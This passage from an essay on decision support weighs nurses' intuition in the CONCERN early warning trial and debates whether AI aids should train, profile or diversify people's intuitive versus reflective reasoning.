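
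Officers disliked one panel, which used coloured squares to show how closely an aircraft matched the profile of a known threat. They didn't use it as intended, and the designers dropped it. The officers may have preferred to recognise threats themselves, or the squares may have been hard to read.

The Navy also developed training for these teams. Researchers had so far tested the display and the training separately, so *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith) describes a 1999 plan to compare eight teams that had both with eight that had neither.

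### Turning nurses' worry into a score

Nurses often recognise through intuition, rather than from routine measurements, that a patient is getting worse, as Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) report in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*. A nurse may notice that a patient looks paler or seems slightly less alert than yesterday, but usually needs a doctor to act on the concern. Nurses write such observations in the patient's electronic record, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* reports that colleagues rarely read these comments. With paper records, a nurse could at least flag a concern by putting a coloured sheet at the front.

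Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and her colleagues built the CONCERN early warning system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses) to make this worry visible. It uses machine learning to estimate how worried nurses are from what they do and record, without asking them directly. Rossetti (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives two examples. A nurse may measure a patient's blood pressure and pulse every two hours when the ward's rules require it only every six. Or she may hold back a dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is about 60 beats a minute when it is usually about 90.

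The developers trained the model on records of 217,166 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would deteriorate in the next 24 hours, for instance by dying, having a cardiac arrest, developing sepsis or needing intensive care. Every hour, the model calculates a risk score from the last 24 hours of a patient's record. A green, yellow or red icon then appears beside the patient's name in the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. They can click the icon to see what produced the score. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti describes this as "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team".

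### The CONCERN trial

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a year-long trial in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025. The researchers randomly chose 37 of 74 units to display the icons, while the other 37 carried on as usual. They analysed 60,893 hospital stays, leaving out patients who were receiving palliative care or had asked not to be resuscitated.

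| Outcome | Units with CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | n/a |
| Death as the first serious event | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk |
| Sepsis as the first serious event | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned move to intensive care as the first serious event | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 11.2% shorter, as reported |

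Chance could explain the differences in cardiac arrests and in readmissions within 30 days. The figure for length of stay is doubtful because it doesn't match the ratio that Rossetti and colleagues give alongside it (0.914), which means that stays were 8.6% shorter.

The risk of death was 35.6% lower with the system, but few of these patients died. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research for doctors, gives the death rates as 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, so hospitals would have to use it for about 250 stays to prevent one death. That is still a large benefit for a system that displays an icon on a screen.

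The table's death count includes only patients whose first serious event was death, so it leaves out anyone who moved to intensive care and died there. The CONCERN units had more of these moves, so they could have had deaths that the table doesn't show. At the usual-care rates, they would have had about 314 deaths and 447 moves to intensive care. They had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more moves, so deaths would still have been lower even if all 58 extra patients had died.

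Rossetti and colleagues think the extra moves to intensive care help the system save lives, because doctors can treat patients there before they become critically ill. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* describes a later analysis of 1,013 stays with an unplanned move to intensive care, in which patients from CONCERN units died less often than those from other units. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if the icons led doctors to move less ill patients who would have survived anyway.

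The researchers randomised whole units, and with only 74 of them the two groups could differ by chance. The usual-care group included 12 of the 21 intensive care units, where patients are sicker. The researchers adjusted for this and for patients' other illnesses, and the estimate for deaths hardly changed.

### Was it the nurses' intuition?

The trial compared units with the whole system to units with none of it, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from nurses' intuition. A nurse may check a patient every two hours because she senses something is wrong, but she may also do it because the last reading was bad or a doctor asked her to. Rossetti's example of the withheld metoprolol is closer to deliberation, since the nurse compares two heart rates and knows what the drug does. The model also uses information such as the time of day and how long the patient has been in hospital.

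A study from June 2026 helps to separate nurses' behaviour from the ordinary clinical data. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, trained models to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. They scored each model with the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of deteriorating patients who set off an alarm):

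F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect model scores 1. A model scores 0.25 if, for example, a quarter of its alarms are right and it catches a quarter of the patients who deteriorate.

| Information in the model | F-measure |
|---|---|
| Clinical data, such as pulse and blood pressure | 0.16 |
| Patterns in nurses' recording | 0.19 |
| Both | 0.25 |

The patterns in nurses' recording therefore contain useful information that the clinical data don't, as one would expect if nurses notice things that the instruments miss. The clinical data also add information, so a hospital has no reason to choose between them. But even the combined model is a poor predictor on its own, because death and cardiac arrest are rare. The study used past records, so it can't show whether the combined model would save more lives than CONCERN. Rossetti was one of the study's researchers.

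The benefit could also come from faster communication. A worried nurse may struggle to persuade a doctor to come, and a red icon that both can see may be enough to persuade them. In that case, a button marked "I'm worried about this patient" might work as well as a model that infers the worry. Douw and colleagues discuss a similar idea, making nurses' worry an official reason to call a hospital's emergency team. The CONCERN units also received training, posters and pocket cards, which may have made staff more alert to deterioration in general.

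A trial with more groups could test these explanations. Some units would use CONCERN, some the worry button, and some the same coloured icons as CONCERN but with a score based only on clinical data. If the button worked as well as CONCERN, hospitals could do without the model. If the clinical icons worked as well, the nurses' patterns would matter less than showing everyone the same warning.

### When nurses know that the system uses their recording

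The model learned from records that nurses made between 2015 and 2019, before the icons existed. Once nurses know that extra checks can turn an icon red, they may start to record differently, adding a few readings to get a doctor to come quickly or leaving some out to avoid a fuss. A yellow icon may also lead a nurse to check the patient more often, and the extra checks may raise the score further even though nobody has noticed anything new about the patient.

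The researchers foresaw that nurses' recording might change, and originally planned to update the model every three months. After checking its performance at the first site, they decided that it needed no changes and used the same version throughout. This is reassuring about the first year, but nurses may take longer to learn what affects the score. Columbia University describes plans to evaluate the system across five American health systems, which should provide better evidence if the researchers track its accuracy at each site for several years.

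Recording may also change for reasons unrelated to CONCERN. A hospital might set stricter rules about how often nurses take readings, or buy monitors that record every patient's pulse and blood pressure automatically. If every patient has a reading every 15 minutes, the number of readings no longer shows which patients a nurse is worried about. The simplest way to find out would then be to ask the nurse.

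## Arguments for and against support for intuitive reasoning

CONCERN uses nurses' intuition without trying to change how nurses think. Some designers want to go further and build aids that improve people's intuition or give it more weight in their decisions. Others think that such aids would do harm, or that the effort should go into other work.

### Improving intuition instead of interrupting it

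Danry and Maes make the most direct case for supporting intuition. They want decision aids to improve people's fast judgements, which do not change when people are prompted to reflect.

Suppose Marta reads 100 emails a day and a few of them are scams. An aid that makes her pause for 15 seconds over each email takes 25 minutes a day. Ten hours of practice at spotting scams would take as much time as 24 days of using the aid, and if the practice worked, she would keep the benefit afterwards.

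Danry and Maes sort the possible techniques into five kinds.

| Kind of technique | Example | Effort for the user | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on reflection | The user must answer before the AI does | High | Users tire of it or come to depend on it |
| Selective reflection | A prompt appears only when a mistake seems likely | Medium | The prompt comes at the wrong moment |
| Cued intuition | The aid hides names and photographs, or highlights weak evidence | Low | Users may not know that the aid has changed what they see |
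| Shaping intuitions | The aid labels a personal attack in an argument as a fallacy | Medium | Users may reject the label or fail to apply it elsewhere |
| Creating new intuitions | The user practises on many cases with feedback | Low each time | Training takes time and may not carry over to other tasks |

Cued intuition needs the least from the user, but the designer has to know which cues mislead. A company can hide applicants' names because a name has no bearing on how well someone will do the job. But nobody knows whether Ruth's memory of her lonely winter is misleading or the most important cue she has.

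The value of new intuitions depends on their cues staying reliable. Scammers change their methods, so a year after her training Marta may be looking for signs that they no longer leave. Danry and Maes cite studies in which training on logic or common fallacies helped people detect bad arguments later. They propose a framework but don't test an aid built on it.

The best reply to their argument is in their own table. If a program could pick out the five most suspicious emails, Marta would stop for only 75 seconds a day, and ten hours of training would take as much of her time as 480 days of stopping. The time spent reflecting is therefore a strong objection to constant prompting but a much weaker one to selective prompting. Training intuition seems most worthwhile for frequent judgements that get quick feedback and that no program can sort into safe and doubtful cases. A nurse's glance at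 a patient may be one example.

### Whether reflection deserves its reputation

Some philosophers question why people should trust reflection more than intuition. Hilary Kornblith, in *On Reflection* (2012), points out that people reflect because their unexamined beliefs might be unreliable, but reflection might be unreliable too. If every belief needs checking for that reason, so does the result of each check, and the checking never ends. Lisa Bortolotti, in *Does reflection lead to wise choices?* (2011), draws on psychological evidence that thinking about reasons often fails to improve people's choices and that experts often judge by intuition.

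Whether a second look helps depends on how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right ones it spoils. Let p be the chance that someone's first answer is right, f the share of wrong first answers that reflection corrects, and s the share of right ones that it spoils. Then

gain from reflecting = (1 − p) × f − p × s

Suppose reflection corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. A beginner whose first answers are right half the time would gain ten percentage points in accuracy by reflecting, while an expert whose first answers are right 90% of the time would lose six. At these rates, reflection lowers accuracy once first answers are right more than 75% of the time.

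Defenders of reflection can reply that experts probably change fewer of their right answers to wrong ones than beginners do. They can also cite experiments in which reflection helped, such as the one in which Lawson and colleagues asked people for two answers. Kornblith can accept this, since he denies only that reflection is reliable just because it is reflection. He is right about that, but the point doesn't favour intuition. It gives designers a reason to record answers before and after a prompt to reflect, on cases with known outcomes, and to drop the prompt if it makes more answers wrong than it corrects.

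### Choices that express who someone is

Before his engagement, Charles Darwin listed reasons for and against marrying, including "terrible loss of time". Many people find this odd, though they would think such a list sensible before choosing an investment. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) suggest in *Deciding to be Authentic* that this is because people think some choices should reflect their true selves, and believe that intuition does this better than deliberation.

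In one experiment, 631 people read about two characters who each had to choose a partner, a charity or an investment. Each character had a gut feeling and had also scored the options on a list, and her feeling and her list favoured the same option. One character acted on the feeling and the other on the list. Participants were asked whose decision better reflected her true self, and they leaned towards the character who followed her feeling, with averages of 4.3 to 4.4 on a six-point scale where 3.5 was neutral. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how far people ought to rely on intuition and on deliberation.

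| Decision | Ought to rely on intuition | Ought to rely on deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a partner | 4.83 | 4.45 |
| Choosing a charity | 4.05 | 5.16 |
| Choosing an investment | 3.04 | 5.96 |

Even for choosing a partner, people recommended deliberation almost as strongly as intuition.

Another experiment tested whether a concern for authenticity changes what people recommend. Its 177 participants read about Alex, who faced an important but unspecified decision. Half read that Alex thought it extremely important for the decision to reflect his true self, and half that he thought this not important at all. The first group recommended intuition more strongly, by 1.36 points out of seven, and was less willing for Alex to follow a recommendation from an expert (by 1.50 points) or an AI (by 1.70). The two groups recommended deliberation about equally. When Oktar and Lombrozo repeated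 the experiment with 526 people and specified the decision, authenticity explained only about 2% of the differences in how strongly people recommended intuition, compared with 15% before.

These results show what people believe about intuition, and those beliefs may be false. A better argument comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul, whose work Oktar and Lombrozo discuss. Someone who lets experts decide whether she should have a child might learn which choice is best for her without understanding why. This is a good reason not to let an AI make such a choice. But it isn't a reason to prefer intuition over deliberation, because Ruth also gains understanding by working through her table.

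In *How stress influences our morality*, Caviola and Faulmüller give a reason to doubt that gut reactions reveal a true self. They describe studies in which stress changed people's moral judgements and made them less likely to give to charity, and they conclude that reflective judgements probably better represent what people care about. They discuss moral choices, but Ruth's dread may also change with how stressful her week has been.

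Even a choice that expresses a person's identity depends on predictions, and quick predictions can be faulty. *Fast optimism, slow realism?* (Sjåstad and Baumeister, 2020) reports four experiments, with 2,116 people in total, in which people were more optimistic about their own futures when they answered quickly. Ruth's hunch is pessimistic, but someone who feels sure that a move will make him happy may have reason to reconsider.

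### When everyone's aid reasons the same way

Critics also worry that AI aids will make people think alike. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that language models favour common ways of writing and reasoning because their developers train them to predict likely text, and that people absorb these patterns and write more text that follows them. They add that the step-by-step reasoning now usual in these models may discourage intuitive and associative thinking.

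Such a loss of variety can make a group's decisions worse even when each person improves. Suppose nine managers vote on whether to buy a company, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If an aid makes each manager right 80% of the time, but they all reason as it does and always agree, the group is right only 80% of the time. With three managers, the majority would be right 78% of the time without the aid, so the aid would help slightly.

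Most of the evidence comes from writing and brainstorming. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but less varied as a group, and in which people who brainstormed with AI produced a narrower range of ideas. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), AI help improved students' essays but made their structure more alike. Changing the instructions to the same AI could make the essays more varied, so the effect depends on how designers set up the aid. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single assistant may lead many writers to similar ideas, while several assistants with different roles could show them more possibilities.

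Critics also disagree about which way AI will shift people's reasoning. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) warns that AI will draw people away from logical deduction and towards reasoning from correlations, which is nearly the opposite of what Sourati and colleagues fear.

The argument is sound for groups that pool their members' judgements, although it supports variety rather than intuition. Nine managers who trained their intuition with the same program might also make the same mistakes. A company could protect some of the variety by having each manager record a view before opening the aid. Ruth is deciding alone, so her decision depends little on whether other people with job offers reason as she does.

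### Fitting the aid to the task

Hammond thought that the task should determine how people think. His own evidence for this was weak, but Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for skilled intuition, a valid environment and practice with feedback, provide a better argument for it. People don't meet these conditions just by preferring intuition. Ruth may trust her feelings more than her analytical colleague does, but that doesn't make them a better guide to a city where neither has lived.

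Supporters of fitting decision aids to people can correctly answer that experience is a characteristic of the user. A feverish child presents the same cues to a medical student and to a doctor with twenty years' experience, but only the doctor has had the chance to learn from thousands of such children. This is a reason to ask users about their experience, not about whether they like to trust their hunches.

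Fitting an aid to a person's preference might also entrench mistakes. Tom says the ball costs ten cents and feels fairly sure of it. An aid that always gave him what felt natural would never make him practise the check he skips. Danry and Maes see a similar danger in their own proposals, and want researchers to test whether training intuition reinforces biases or makes people worse at other kinds of reasoning.

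The best argument for fitting aids to how people prefer to think is that people may refuse to use an aid they dislike, and then it can't correct their mistakes. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the check short. In a study by Ayal and colleagues, less analytical students gained at least as much as the others from being told to think analytically, so people can benefit from a way of thinking they don't prefer. Entrenchment is a serious risk in decisions people repeat. If Halima misjudges old vans, an aid that reinforces her judgement will help her repeat the mistake with each van she buys. Ruth rarely faces her decision, so an aid is less likely to entrench a habit.

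### A record of someone's weak points

Danry and Maes want decision aids to build "cognitive maps", or models of how a person reasons, to detect when a user needs help. A program would infer these maps, including the person's typical mistakes, from everyday activity such as writing, searching and email.

An aid could use such a map to step in before a likely mistake, but a seller could also use it to cause one. If the map shows that Ruth gives in whenever a message makes her imagine regretting a missed chance, the aid might warn her when she receives such a message, but a recruiter with access to the map would know to write one. Tailored arguments swayed people in the experiment on investment advice, which gives some reason to take this risk seriously.

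Danry and Maes acknowledge the risks of manipulation and surveillance. They ask designers to explain how an aid influences its users, and to let users control both the influence and the data. This is hard for cued intuition, which works largely because people don't stop to examine the cues. Still, an aid could list everything it had hidden or highlighted for users to read later.

Teachers and doctors learn people's weaknesses, and most use that knowledge well, so a profile of a user's thinking style isn't harmful in itself. The danger depends on who holds it and what they gain from the user's choice. A profile held by an online shop, which gains from each sale, is much riskier than one that stays on the user's own computer. Researchers have not yet shown that fitting an aid to someone's thinking style improves decisions, so designers have little evidence of a benefit that would justify even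 a modest risk.

### Reasons that other people can check

Some decisions affect people who had no part in making them. If an official refuses someone a benefit because of a hunch, the applicant has no reasoning to dispute. Inbar, Cone and Gilovich (2010), in *People's Intuitions About Intuitive Insight and Intuitive Choice*, note that people find it hard to justify intuitive preferences in terms that others readily understand. They also describe how a hunch can reflect prejudice. Someone who watches many films that exaggerate the crimes of an ethnic group may come to feel strongly that its members are dangerous, and would have to reason about that feeling to discover that it came from a distorted source.

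Koon suggests that a decision aid could help by arguing with its user. An official would state a claim, the AI would raise objections, and the exchange would leave a record that others could follow. Koon also describes tools that help a rejected loan applicant find the smallest change that would lead to approval, which a hunch could not supply.

The reasons people write down for a decision may not be the ones that led them to it. An official who dislikes an applicant can look for a respectable reason to refuse, and an AI that is good at arguing will make one easier to find. Written reasons are still useful, because an appeal panel can check whether they are true and whether the official applied them to other applicants.

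People who decide for others should have to give reasons for their final decision, but not for every step leading to it. A doctor with a gut feeling about a feverish child can examine the child again without justifying the feeling. A social worker can visit a family because something seemed wrong, but needs better grounds to remove a child. If an organisation recorded its staff's hunches and how often they proved right, the record would be evidence that others could check.

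### Several views and no profile

Koon's case for supporting intuition is more modest than Danry and Maes's. Koon wants aids to leave room for every way of reasoning, and doubts that designers can predict which parts of a problem a given person will handle well. Koon therefore proposes a toolkit and lists 23 ways of using AI, including simulating a plan, looking up similar cases and weighing trade-offs. The user decides which to use, and may need fewer with experience.

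Such an aid doesn't need a profile of its user. Ruth's aid could include her table, a map of where her friends live and an account of an ordinary Tuesday in the new city, and she could open whichever she liked. If she does think best with pictures, she can find that out without a questionnaire. Huber's point about systems that offer a choice applies here too.

All this assumes that people choose the views that help them, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the 1979 experiment, people did best with the reports they expected to be easiest, but in Buçinca's experiment, they resisted bad AI advice best with the designs they liked least. The ChatGPT experiment suggests that people who feel sure of a wrong answer may not look for help at all. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* notes that extra AI assistants can also distract or overload people.

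A designer can deal with much of this by opening the aid with the view that works best on average and keeping the others one click away. Checks that prevent serious errors should appear whether or not the user asks for them. Koon, who wants users to direct the process, concedes that human intuition is prone to many biases and that people and AI may produce new kinds of error together. With those limits, the argument for several views is a strong objection to profiling, because several views give people most of the expected benefit of fitting the aid to each user without anyone having to classify them.

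### What people say they want

To help decide whether to support intuitive reasoning, designers could ask people how they want to make decisions. Inbar and colleagues had 22 students rate 25 decisions on a scale from 1 (rely only on intuition) to 9 (rely only on reason). The ratings ran from 3 for choosing a dessert to 9 for choosing the site of a toxic waste dump. The average was 6.27, so the students leaned towards reason overall.

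Another group rated how objectively anyone could tell whether each decision had turned out well. The higher this rating, the more the students favoured reason (a correlation of 0.89). They also favoured reason for decisions seen as a series of steps (0.82), while the importance of the decision had a much weaker correlation with their answers (0.28). Inbar and colleagues conclude that people match the method to the task. People think of reasoning as precise and orderly, so it seems to them to suit decisions that look precise and orderly.

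People also admire deliberation in others. *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* reports that people asked to describe someone with good judgement mostly used words such as "thoughtful" and "level-headed". In *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers*, Raoelison and De Neys (2026) asked 241 people to rate six descriptions of reasoners who relied on intuition or deliberation and differed in accuracy. Participants, including intuitive thinkers, rated the deliberators higher.

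In De Neys's 2025 experiments, people still preferred reasoners who deliberate to those who rely on intuition when both were equally accurate, so the preference isn't just a judgement about accuracy. People may be right that someone who deliberates will be easier to question or more reliable on a new problem, but their preference doesn't show that a decision aid works.

Preferences also depend on how a decision is presented. Inbar and colleagues gave 41 students a version of the marble problem, with two jars and a freshly baked cookie as the prize. When the draw alone decided who won, 38% chose the jar with the better odds, compared with 70% when the draw was the first of three tasks set out in a flow chart. The experimenter had nearly guessed the hypothesis, which may have influenced the students, but another experiment with different materials found a similar effect. A designer who lays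 out a decision as a series of steps may therefore create the preference for reason that users later report.

In Oktar and Lombrozo's survey of 654 people about twelve kinds of decision, people also said that they relied on intuition more than they should. On average, they rated their actual reliance at 4.69 out of seven and the reliance they thought was right at 4.25. A decision aid could support either level, and the survey doesn't show which would lead to better choices.

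Preferences are still useful for predicting what people will accept. Oktar and Lombrozo's participants were least willing to recommend expert advice for choosing a partner and most willing for choosing an investment. An aid that told people which partner to choose would probably have few users, even if its predictions were good.

In personal choices, how someone prefers to decide can also affect how well the decision turns out. If Ruth would feel that a job chosen by adding up scores wasn't really her own choice, she might enjoy the job less. An aid could ask her about this before offering to score her options.
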